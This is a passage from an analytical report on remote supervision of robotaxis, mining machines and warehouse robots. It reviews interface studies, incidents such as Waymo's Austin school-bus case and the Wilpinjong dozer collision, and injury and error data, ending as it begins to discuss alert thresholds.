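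The touch screen also reduced errors. On a wavy path, participants covered 91 percent of the target area with it and 84 percent with the joystick. The area wiped by mistake outside a rectangular target fell from 17 percent of the target's size with the joystick to 4 percent with the touch screen. Participants were both faster and more accurate with the touch screen, so the trade-off between speed and accuracy holds only for a given set of controls. García Cárdenas and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the arm directly matching the finger's movement, whereas joystick users had to translate an angle into a speed.

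In a third condition, the arm did the whole job after one click. Participants reported the lowest workload in this condition, 31 out of 100, compared with 43 for the touch screen and 52 for the joystick. The researchers compared times only for the two manual methods and included the one-click mode as a lower limit on workload. All participants controlled a single arm after a short practice session, so the study cannot show what would happen if they had to switch between several arms.

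The evidence is weaker for interfaces where the operator chooses a manoeuvre instead of steering. In Tener and Lanir's design, the operator picks a command such as "bypass from left", and the vehicle works out the steering. Fourteen experienced remote operators tried a clickable prototype with three scenarios, and the study assessed usability and acceptance. In Wolf and Diermeyer's online study, 36 participants guided a car by clicking waypoints on a series of photographs, then rated the interface's usability and chose between two versions of the display. Neither study provides a slip rate or compares its method with remote driving.

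Tener and Lanir argue that commands such as "left" or "right", which leave the steering to the software, are safer than remote driving, partly because Waymo reports fewer crashes per mile for its automated cars than for human drivers. Those crash rates are a reason to let the software steer, but they are little evidence of how often an operator would press "left" when they meant "right".

Fewer inputs should mean fewer slips, but each slip may matter more. If every input carried a 1 percent chance of a slip, an operator would make at least one slip in about 10 percent of requests with ten inputs and about 3 percent of requests with three. A bad stroke in a drawn path affects a short stretch of road, and the operator can redraw it. In the ROADS simulator, a suggested path could extend 185 metres ahead, the car set off without further confirmation, and the operator had no quick way to delete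 the path and stop the car.

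## What operator errors have road fleets recorded?

Public records tie only a few robotaxi incidents to a remote worker's error, and they rarely show what the worker saw on the screen. The best documented case is from Austin, Texas, where a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus on 12 January 2026 after a remote agent incorrectly answered the car's query.

### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 that morning, in daylight and clear weather, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past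 the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, and there was no crash.

The agent had to judge a scene remotely and answer yes or no. The NTSB has not described the agent's screen or how long the agent took, so we can't tell whether the error was a mistake (misjudging the scene) or a slip (meaning "Yes" but pressing the wrong button). The question also had two parts, whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could have been an answer to either.

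Automation bias seems an unlikely explanation. The car had stopped, and nothing in its question suggested that the signals were off, so an agent who deferred to the car would probably have answered "Yes".

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had given them outdated information. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection seems likely to be the cause. Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and this agent was in Michigan. At least one other vehicle drove past the bus between the car's stop and the agent's answer, so the picture would probably have had to be several seconds old to show the bus with its signals off. The usual delay for Waymo's American centres is a fraction of a second. A frozen or blurred video could still have misled the agent, and the NTSB has not ruled that out.

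Guesses about the agent's training and attention are harder to test. Waymo says in its letter to the senator that agents must pass a certification test for each type of request before they answer live ones, but the NTSB has not said whether this agent had passed the relevant test. The agent may have hurried, or may have seen other cars driving past and concluded that the bus was not loading, but there is no public evidence for either explanation.

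In September 2026, the NTSB still described its findings as preliminary. It has reported a wrong answer but has not yet determined the probable cause, which could include the design of the question or the software's response to the answer. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), therefore overstates the findings. When the NTSB opened the investigation in January, it expected to need 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

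### The same violation without a wrong answer

Other Waymo cars had already passed school buses for a different reason, which Waymo explained in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. After a software release in August 2025, cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes set off again to get out of the way, because their software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. It finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November, about eight weeks before the Austin incident.

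In these cases, as in the one on 12 January, a car stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it. A roadside witness could not have told the difference, so a count of school-bus violations does not show how often agents gave wrong answers.

The violations continued after the update. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one on 25 March 2026 and does not mention a remote agent. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Some of the later incidents may also have involved wrong answers from agents, which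 NHTSA's inquiry could establish.

In January, Waymo also told CBS News that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week, that none of the incidents had involved a collision, and that human drivers in the Austin school district had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. These figures are relevant to whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, but a fair comparison would also need the number of times human drivers met a stopped bus. We can't use them to estimate the agents' error rate, because we don't know how many of the encounters led to a question for an agent.

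Two years earlier, in January 2024, a Waymo car went through a red light after another incorrect command from a remote agent, as Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, reported in *Forbes* that March. A moped rider entering the junction lost control and fell but did not hit the car, and no injuries were reported. The agent was again advising a car that drove itself. Little is public about the agent's display or why they missed the light. The car detects traffic lights with its own cameras but still followed the command.

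### Can a vehicle reject bad advice?

In both Waymo cases, the car's own check of what the agent told it should have been the final safeguard. For his inquiry, Senator Markey sent 14 questions on 3 February 2026 to each of Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office concluded that all seven had claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and that the Austin incident cast doubt on this.

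Six of the seven letters contain such a claim. May Mobility writes that its software must approve every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Nuro designs its software to override any input that could create a risk. Zoox makes the strongest claim, that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Tesla's letter describes limits on commands, such as checks of the connection and the vehicle's condition before the vehicle accepts any, but makes no claim about rejecting advice. Unless Tesla said more in private, the senator's office overstated the agreement between the companies.

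The companies' examples mostly concern obstacles that sensors can detect, such as the cyclist in Waymo's letter. The agent in Austin instead told the software that the bus had no active signals, and once the software accepted this, nothing required it to keep waiting. It may have checked the road ahead for people, found nobody, and worked as Waymo intended, but the NTSB has not said what the software checked.

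Waymo made a related argument about the earlier software fault, telling NHTSA that its cars could still use all their sensors to detect and avoid people while passing a stopped bus. That reduces the danger, but the law makes drivers wait because a child can step out from behind a bus too late for any car to stop.

The Austin case therefore shows that Waymo's vehicles do not always reject unsafe advice. The narrower claim that a vehicle will refuse to drive into something it can detect could still be true. The case does not show how other companies' vehicles would have responded.

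A car can also give its own evidence some weight after a person has answered. Suppose the software considers it 80 percent likely that a bus's signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98 percent of the time, independently of the software. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.80 × 0.02) ÷ (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.98) = 7.5 percent.

Although the agent is very probably right, a 7.5 percent chance of driving past a bus that is loading children is far too high when waiting takes about a minute. Software that replaces its own estimate with the agent's answer no longer accounts for that risk. Whether Waymo's software did this in Austin is not public.

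### How much delay matters

The companies also reported very different delays between vehicle and operator. The figures in the table come from their letters and later correspondence with Markey's office.

| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Not published |
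| Nuro | 200 | Not published |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | 150 for US centres, 250 for centres abroad | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 |

The senator's office treats the differences as a safety concern and points to 2019 research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

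The companies reply that their vehicles do not depend on a person's reactions. Interiano writes that Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe even if nobody answers a request. Motional and Zoox say their vehicles can stop or pull over on their own if the connection fails. The senator's office counters that a vehicle that must pull over when it loses contact evidently relies on its operators. It may rely on them to complete its trip, but this does not show that it needs them to avoid a crash, which is what the companies deny.

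The companies' argument that milliseconds of delay matter little is the stronger one for remote assistance. If an agent takes five seconds to answer, another 100 milliseconds adds only 2 percent. The bigger concern is how old the agent's view of the scene is when the vehicle acts on the answer, because in those five seconds a bus may put out its stop arms or a pedestrian may step off the kerb.

The senator's letter asked for the time from a vehicle's request until a person begins to respond, and from the person's input until the vehicle acts. Most of the published figures instead give the time data takes to travel. Waymo comes closest to an answer, saying that the average time from request to response is "a matter of seconds". An average doesn't show how long responses took on bad days, such as the day of the San Francisco power cut.

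### Two crashes under remote driving

Delay matters much more when the remote operator is driving. Tesla was the only one of the seven companies to say its operators may drive a vehicle directly, and it gave no latency figures. At least two of its robotaxis appear to have crashed under remote control, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, which cites TechCrunch's reading of crash reports to NHTSA. Tesla had previously asked the regulator to withhold parts of these reports.

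Remote operators were driving in two robotaxi crashes in Austin, both with no passengers on board and a safety monitor behind the wheel. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help and a remote operator took over. The operator increased the car's speed, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator drove a robotaxi into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph.

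In both cases, a remote operator was steering a car and controlling its speed when the car hit a fixed object. The cause of the error is unknown. The operator may not have seen the object, may have misjudged the distance, or may have steered correctly but too late. The available accounts do not describe the display or the controls.

Tesla's main safeguard is the 10 mph limit on remote driving described in its March 2026 letter. The January crash happened within that limit, so the limit may have reduced the force of the impact but did not prevent it. At 9 mph, a car travels about 13 feet per second. With a 300-millisecond delay and one second for the operator to react, it would travel about 17 feet before it began to brake, so braking could not prevent a collision with a barricade closer than that.

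The safety monitor behind the wheel was a second safeguard and could, in principle, have braked without any transmission delay. The monitor in the July crash had just asked someone else to deal with the problem, though, and may have assumed that the remote operator could see the fence. Skitka's experiments with pairs suggest that a second person can add very little protection if each leaves the checking to the other. But there is no evidence of what either monitor was thinking or whether they had time to act.

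Tesla has not published how often its operators drive remotely, so their crash rate cannot be compared with that of its software or of drivers in the car.

### A monitor who stopped watching

The clearest case of automation complacency on the road involved a safety driver inside the vehicle. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by experimental software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* includes the case. The safety driver sat behind the wheel, and her task was to watch the road continuously and take over with the ordinary steering wheel and pedals if the software went wrong.

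In its 2019 report on the crash, the NTSB found that the driver's phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked back at the road only about a second before the impact. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. It gave the driver an audible warning only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

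The driver made what this report calls an omission error. Unlike most incident records, this one also supports a finding of complacency, because a camera in the car recorded where she was looking. A car travelling at about 40 mph at night needs almost constant watching, and a single miss can kill someone. Moray and Inagaki's objection that even a person who checks at the optimal rate will miss some signals is therefore weak here.

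Several safeguards had also failed or were missing. Uber's modified Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving. Uber had also programmed its software to wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash, and its managers rarely reviewed the camera recordings that could have shown drivers using their phones. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor as part of the probable cause, along with Uber's weak supervision of its drivers and its lack of adequate measures against complacency.

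The driver in Tempe was responsible for only one car, so dividing her attention between vehicles was not the problem. Her closest counterparts in a fleet are staff who monitor vehicles that seldom need help. Zoox, for instance, writes in its letter that its remote staff monitor the fleet as well as answer requests. These staff cannot brake a car themselves.

### Incidents that were mainly machine failures

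Some well-known robotaxi incidents involved remote staff at some point but were not operator errors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then set off again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. No remote operator had told it to move. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles to change this behaviour. People at the company later made serious errors of disclosure, not fleet supervision, when they failed to tell regulators clearly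 about the dragging.

The robotaxi did not need an operator's approval to move after the collision. If it had, the operator might have seen the pedestrian, or might have missed her and approved the move. Waymo writes in its letter that its cars can also pull over after a collision without waiting for an agent's confirmation. That makes sense on a fast road, where a stopped car is a danger, but it relies on the software recognising when the car must not move.

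In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica braked from 17 mph but struck a child, who fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost at once. According to the NTSB, a remote agent in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Nothing in the agency's preliminary account suggests that the agent made an error.

There is also no evidence so far that remote staff caused Waymo's freeway incidents in November 2026. Three of its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Waymo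 said the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

Similar incidents in the spring had led to a recall in June. NHTSA attributed them to software that could let a car enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed. The November incidents may have the same cause. If the cars did not detect the closures, they may never have sent a request for help, and no agent would have had a chance to make an error. An investigator could settle this by checking the cars' logs for requests and answers.

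### Who may do the work

Markey's office objects that about half of Waymo's agents hold only a Philippine driver's licence, since traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo replies that it trains these agents on local road rules, retrains them every six months, and reserves the most complex tasks for its US-based staff. The other six companies require US licences, although Motional makes exceptions for a few agents who cannot get one because of a physical disability.

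Knowing the local rules clearly matters for questions about school buses. But a driving licence is weak evidence that a person can read a camera image correctly in a few seconds, and the wrong answer in Austin came from an agent in Michigan. Waymo's tests of colour vision and spatial recognition, and its certification tests for each type of request, are closer to the work agents do. Waymo does not publish how well agents' scores predict their errors.

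Working hours vary as much as licences do. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's shifts last 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, and Tesla's operators typically spend 7.5 hours at their desks. Laboratory evidence on long watches favours shorter periods of work, but Mackworth's participants watched a screen without pause, which is a different task from waiting for requests. Only error records from the companies could show whether Aurora's operators make more errors late in a shift.

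In 2026, Markey's office found no federal standards for this work, though some requirements apply in particular places or to particular companies. Zoox says its training follows a section of California's rules on autonomous vehicles, and its federal exemption for vehicles without standard controls comes with training and reporting conditions. Nuro says California's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its remote assistants in the state before adding them to the company's permits. Elsewhere, companies can follow a voluntary code, such as the best practice for remote assistance that an industry consortium published in 2023. Waymo had the inspection company TÜV SÜD audit its programme against that code in 2025. The audit covered training and daily operations, but Waymo's summary of it gives no error rate.

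Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote assistance and is preparing a bill to regulate it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. NHTSA already asks for some details of remote assistance when it investigates individual crashes. After the Santa Monica collision, it asked Waymo when the car had requested remote help, where the help came from and how long the transmission delay was. To identify operator errors, it would also need to ask what the agent saw, what they answered and whether the answer was right.

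## What do warehouses, factories and mines show?

Safety regulators have published more about errors with industrial machines than companies running driverless road vehicles have about remote assistance. Some of their reports describe the operator's screen, what people told each other, and which barrier was missing. The mining reports are the most detailed. In *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, a review for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) found 61 incidents with driverless machines in Western Australia's official records from January 2010 to May 2021, 53 involving haul trucks and 8 involving drill rigs.

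### Control rooms and workers on the ground

Mines call the fleet supervisor a controller. The controller works from a room at the mine or in a distant city, planning the trucks' work, changing their routes and zones, and answering radio and telephone calls from people in the pit. In Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, one controller says that each controller looks after 25 trucks on average, whereas a manned mine has 40 drivers who can think for themselves. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite another researcher who saw controllers work without a break for up to six hours, and sometimes for a whole 12-hour shift.

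Controllers depend on people in the pit to tell them what the screen does not show. SafetyLine's *Robotic firefighting technology contains potential truck fire* describes a case in which workers noticed smoke coming from a driverless truck and told the control room, which sent the truck to park away from the main haul road. Burgess-Limerick (2020) had already warned in *Human-Systems Integration for the Safe Implementation of Automation* that with fewer people on site at automated mines, there is less chance that someone will notice a problem.

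Operators of underground loaders have more to do for each machine. At the NorthParkes mine in Australia, they drive the loader remotely to fill its bucket, then let it travel and dump the load by itself. One person could run four loaders, but the crews found this too tiring and settled on three.

In warehouses and factories, much of the work takes place beside the machine. When a robot stops, a worker walks over, removes an obstacle or clears a jam, and restarts it. This worker might not supervise a fleet, but is in danger if someone in a control room can start the machine while the worker is touching it.

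### One wrong map, many trucks

During a night shift in August 2014, a driverless truck at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia hit a water cart, a manned vehicle that wets the roads. According to *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* from WorkSafe WA, the state's safety regulator, a control room operator had told the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground or told drivers what it was for.

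The water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen for following the truck's path but did not realise soon enough that the truck would turn. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The driver was slightly injured.

WorkSafe WA criticises the way the mine planned and assigned roads in the control system, and does not list the operator's command among the causes. Any other truck with the same assignment would have turned at the same unmarked place.

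Zones can be wrong in the same way. In May 2018, a driverless drill rig at another open pit crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working, because its updated digital boundary was wrong. The workers saw the rig and called the control room, and it stopped about 15 metres from a manned drill. At Jimblebar, trucks drove into closed areas because people in light vehicles had forgotten to lock the area in the system or had not pressed the button properly.

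One person's omission can also affect every truck on a road. A driver who sees rain slows down, but Jimblebar's driverless trucks could not detect a wet road, so people had to set a speed zone to slow them down. Slides on wet roads made up 27 percent of the driverless truck incidents there, though some may have happened before anyone could know the road was slippery.

Suppose 25 drivers each independently fail to slow down for a wet ramp 2 percent of the time. In a driverless mine with 25 trucks, suppose the controller forgets to enter the speed zone 2 percent of the time. In both mines, an average of 0.5 trucks take the ramp too fast each time it rains. But the drivers almost never all fail together, while one error by the controller sends all 25 trucks down the ramp too fast. A correct entry slows all 25, so automation doesn't necessarily make the road more dangerous. But we can learn little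 about risk from an error rate per command unless we also know how many machines each command reaches.

### Machines that stop and start again

A stationary machine may be shut down, or it may be waiting for an obstacle to clear. On 29 December 2019, two workers at a mine in Western Australia walked up to trucks that had stopped for an obstacle but were not shut down.

A communications trailer had failed, and driverless trucks in the area had stopped. Staff believed that none of the trucks could resume on its own, so they sent the two workers to board two of them and drive them away. Meanwhile, staff were deactivating other vehicles in the area. According to WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (May 2021), the two trucks had never lost their connection. They had stopped because the system kept a protective zone around nearby vehicles that had lost theirs.

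When someone deactivated the last of these vehicles, its zone disappeared and both trucks resumed their previous task, each sounding its horn twice. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The trucks were in "exception" mode, from which they can restart. They should have been in "suspended" mode before anyone approached, so boarding them was a mode error. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the workers did not notice them. WorkSafe WA adds that staff did not clearly understand what the trucks would do in each mode, and that earlier communication faults may have made them less wary. Deactivating the last vehicle released two trucks, and the person who did it may also have believed that the trucks could not move.

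Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that every part of the system worked as designed. The danger came from how the parts and the people interacted, so testing each part on its own would probably not have revealed it.

In December 2015, a driverless forklift restarted and fatally crushed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a bottled-water plant, according to Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018). The plant used driverless forklifts to move pallets. When a forklift's sensors detected an object, it stopped and sounded an alarm until a worker removed the object, according to Safety+Health's *FACEValue*. Loose strips of plastic wrapping often triggered the alarm.

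The man probably bent or knelt under the raised forks, where the sensors could not detect him, to reach a strip of plastic. According to a copy of the state's account at eLCOSH, an online safety library, the forklift was not in emergency-stop mode. Removing the plastic therefore reset it, and the forks came down on him.

Removing the plastic was the normal way to get the forklift moving again. The danger came from reaching in without first making a restart impossible, not from pressing the wrong button or choosing the wrong vehicle. Signs on the forklift warned workers not to stand under the forks, but habit can override a sign when a job has gone well many times before.

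Restarts can also go wrong when nobody is standing nearby. In October 2018, a worker at a Western Australian mine restarted a stopped truck by hand and drove it into the path of another truck. The restarted truck took some time to begin broadcasting its position, and nothing in the cab showed this. In February 2019, a truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine reversed into a parked truck after regaining its Wi-Fi connection. According to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, the regulator later said that control room operators must be competent and that it was "critical that local conditions are verified". Controllers can seldom verify conditions from a map alone, so they need a camera or someone on the ground.

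Mode errors occur with simpler machinery too. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched US mine records from 2010 to 2020 and found 76 cases that mentioned automation. None involved automated mining equipment, but in most cases someone had accidentally switched a machine between manual and automatic, or didn't know which mode it was in. The machines included palletisers, doors and conveyors.

### The Wilpinjong collision

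On 27 May 2019, a trainee at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales was supervising three bulldozers from a trailer, with an experienced operator instructing. Each bulldozer pushed earth along its own lane, then reversed by itself to begin again. While the trainee was trying to find out why one bulldozer had stopped, another reversed into a manned excavator.

The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) reports that the trainee's screen showed four camera views from the selected dozer, with two small views from each of the others in a side panel. Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that the information was available, but not in a form that helped the operator keep track of all the dozers.

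The map did not show the excavator. The excavator lacked one of the mine's two positioning systems, and a damaged sensor had disabled the other. An aerial camera could have provided an overview, but nobody had reset it, and its picture shared a screen with another system.

After a meal break, the excavator driver had discussed the afternoon's work with the trainee and the instructor, but not where each dozer was working. He believed all three dozers had moved to the southern end, but one was still in the north. The ridge of earth that should have separated him from the dozers was missing behind that dozer's slot, and a pile of excavated earth blocked his view.

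The dozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres sideways and kept hitting it while driving towards its programmed position. The dozer stopped after about 14 seconds, when its control system detected that the tracks were slipping. The driver tried to call the operator, but the radio channel was busy. According to the preliminary report by the NSW Resources Regulator, the driver had no other way to stop the dozer. He was not injured.

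The trainee made an omission error by not stopping the moving dozer, which had reported no problem. But there is little reason to call this complacency, because the trainee was busy with another dozer that had stopped with a fault, and could not study every view at once. Unlike the idle robots in the *Attune* study, the stopped dozer held the trainee's attention because somebody had to find the cause of the fault. The collision happened even though the instructor was present.

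Much earlier decisions also mattered. The mine started with one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015 and increased to three in 2017 and four in 2018. In its risk assessment, the mine did not consider whether the extra movements required extra safeguards. It had considered collision avoidance for manned machines but rejected it as not reasonably practicable.

### What barriers and automatic stops can do

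After the collision, the mine fitted the excavator with a positioning system that warns when a dozer comes within 25 metres and stops the dozer at 20 metres. The system also stops a dozer if the excavator enters the dozer's slot. Everyone who enters the area now carries a device that can stop all dozers within 400 metres.

An operator working on one dozer, however conscientious, has to leave the other two largely unwatched. The automatic stop works during that time, and also when two people have different ideas of where a dozer is, as they did at Wilpinjong.

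A stop is safety-rated if its sensors, controls and brakes meet a stated standard of reliability. ISO 17757, the international standard for driverless mining machines, sets reliability requirements for the parts of the control system that affect safety. The regulator's report does not give a rating for Wilpinjong's new system.

Physical separation can protect people without relying on the machine to detect them. Underground mines generally keep people and other vehicles out of the zones where driverless loaders work. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from these loaders and consider separation part of the reason. But a barrier cannot protect people who are already inside the zone, and mines have had incidents in which someone activated a machine while people were working in another part of the same closed zone.

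Lockout is the usual protection for them. A worker switches off the power and puts a personal padlock on the switch before reaching into the machine, so a colleague in the control room can't restart it by mistake. If the dock coordinator at the bottling plant had been able to lock out the forklift and secure the forks, removing the plastic would not have brought them down.

Guards do a similar job for fixed machines. In March 2024, a machine operator at a Georgia-Pacific paper mill in Camas, Washington, called for help with a box-stacking machine four times in an hour, and the machine later crushed the operator to death. The state found that the machine had no safety guards and that the company had not followed basic procedures to prevent accidental starts, and it fined the company $648,292, according to Insurance Journal's *Washington Paper Mill Fined Nearly $650K in Machine Operator Death*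 (2024). The article does not suggest that a remote supervisor made an error.

Automatic stops also have limits. A truck at 40 km/h travels about 11 metres in every second before its brakes take effect. At Jimblebar, trucks that suddenly detected an object sometimes slid out of their lane. The trucks could not tell a tumbleweed from a vehicle, so some of their stops were unnecessary.

A digital boundary also depends on the map and on working sensors, which were the weak points in several of these incidents. Wilpinjong no longer uses earth ridges to separate dozers from manned machines. The dozers' frequent movements had made the ridges unreliable, but without them the mine depends more on its positioning system. Operators can also override a stop for 30 seconds to move a dozer away from a boundary.

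People may take more risks once they expect a machine to stop. In January 2018, a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 metres from a driverless truck, which had braked to avoid it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect the driver trusted the truck too much, because the driver almost certainly saw it. On a wet road, the truck might have slid into the vehicle.

### Incident and death rates

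Driverless mines report far fewer incidents than manned ones. Rio Tinto recorded about 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its manned sites. At Jimblebar, the overall rate of haul truck incidents fell from 590 to 51 per million hours over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks. A tenfold difference is hard to dismiss, although the sites and years differ in other ways, and Rio Tinto's driverless sites are mostly in Australia.

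These rates do not measure controllers' errors. In 18 of the Western Australian incidents, a manned vehicle entered a driverless truck's path, and in seven of those the two collided. Often, the driver of the manned vehicle made the error. Some drivers had misread a screen in the cab that showed where the trucks were going, and one was distracted by it. The rates also leave out any wrong command that caused no reportable incident.

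Low rates also give controllers few incidents to learn from. At 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours, a controller supervising 25 trucks for 2,000 hours a year would average one about every 74 years.

Deaths are rarer still. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched official records and found 41 deaths, or fewer than two a year. Only seven involved mobile robots. In 32 of the 41 cases, the robot struck the person while moving under its own power.

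At least 24 of the 41 people died during robot maintenance. The records describe the task in 17 of those cases, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Workers approach a stopped robot to do these jobs, so the figures support using lockout for short jobs as well as major repairs. The figures don't measure how dangerous each job is, because nobody counted how often workers cleared a jam safely.

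The share of deaths whose descriptions mention maintenance rose from 42 percent in 1992–2004 to 73 percent in 2005–2017. The rise may be partly due to record-keeping, since the official descriptions became much longer from 2011. Reports of non-fatal injuries are also limited by how incidents are described. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe-injury reports to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, calls for more detailed and structured descriptions. Without them, researchers cannot tell a mistaken restart from a mechanical fault.

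### Injuries in robotic warehouses

*Lucy and the chocolate factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2024) found that warehouse robots were associated with 40 percent fewer severe injuries but 77 percent more non-severe ones. The study covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

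George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) distinguishes severe from non-severe injuries. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, caused people to miss work. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and strains, often led to lighter duties but not missed work.

Robots took over much of the heavy lifting and long walks, which plausibly explains the fall in severe injuries. The remaining work was faster and more repetitive, and some workers reported targets two to three times as high as in warehouses without robots. Non-severe injuries rose, especially during busy periods such as Prime Day. Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of this increase to the pace of work.

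Whether robotic warehouses appear more dangerous than others can depend on the injury measure used. OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions. The report found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, more than 54 percent higher than the rate at its other sites. Amazon reports that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable injuries and lost-time injuries than its other sites.

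Different years and definitions may explain part of the disagreement. If severe injuries fall by 40 percent and non-severe ones rise by 77 percent, the total rises only if non-severe injuries made up more than about 34 percent of the original total. An employer can also change the figures without preventing any injuries. If it offers light duties to a worker with a sprained back who would otherwise have stayed at home, the injury is counted as non-severe instead of severe.

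None of these figures measures supervisor error. A worker can strain a shoulder by picking items too fast without anyone missing a fault or restarting the wrong robot.

### Missing error rates

None of these investigations, injury studies or company figures gives the rate at which fleet supervisors miss faults, restart machines wrongly or enter a wrong zone. Nor do they measure how much a new display, procedure or stop reduced such errors. The report on Wilpinjong, for example, lists the changes the mine made but has no count of errors before and after them. More recent fieldwork in *Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025) is about how workers experience working alongside robots in e-commerce warehouses, rather than how often supervisors make errors or what reduces them.

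A mine could measure its rate of wrong restarts as the share of all restarts that happened with a person in the machine's danger area. This rate would include near misses as well as injuries, but the mine would need to know where people were. The two trucks that moved in December 2019 did not detect the workers who were about to board them, so the trucks' logs might have recorded two normal restarts.

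## When do alerts help operators catch failures?

At Wilpinjong, the trainee was busy with a stopped bulldozer while another one reversed into an excavator. Alerts are meant to help in this situation. Software checks every machine continuously and uses a sound or symbol to draw the operator's attention to the one in trouble. How much this helps depends on how often the alerts are wrong and how operators respond once they know the alerts can be wrong.

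### Where to set the threshold

Most alerts compare a measurement with a threshold. A delivery robot's software might score each stop by how likely the robot is to be stuck, and alert the operator when the score passes a set value. Stuck robots tend to score higher than robots waiting for a pedestrian, but the scores overlap. A low threshold catches nearly every failure but produces many false alarms. Raising it reduces false alarms but causes more failures to be missed. Only better sensors or software can reduce false alarms and missed failures at once.

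Suppose one case in 1,000 is a failure, and an alert catches 95 percent of failures but also sounds in 5 percent of normal cases. In 100,000 cases, it would sound for 95 of the 100 failures and 4,995 of the 99,900 normal cases. Only about 1.9 percent of the 5,090 alerts would correspond to actual failures.

The table shows what happens as the threshold rises, if the scores of normal and failed robots follow bell curves of equal width.

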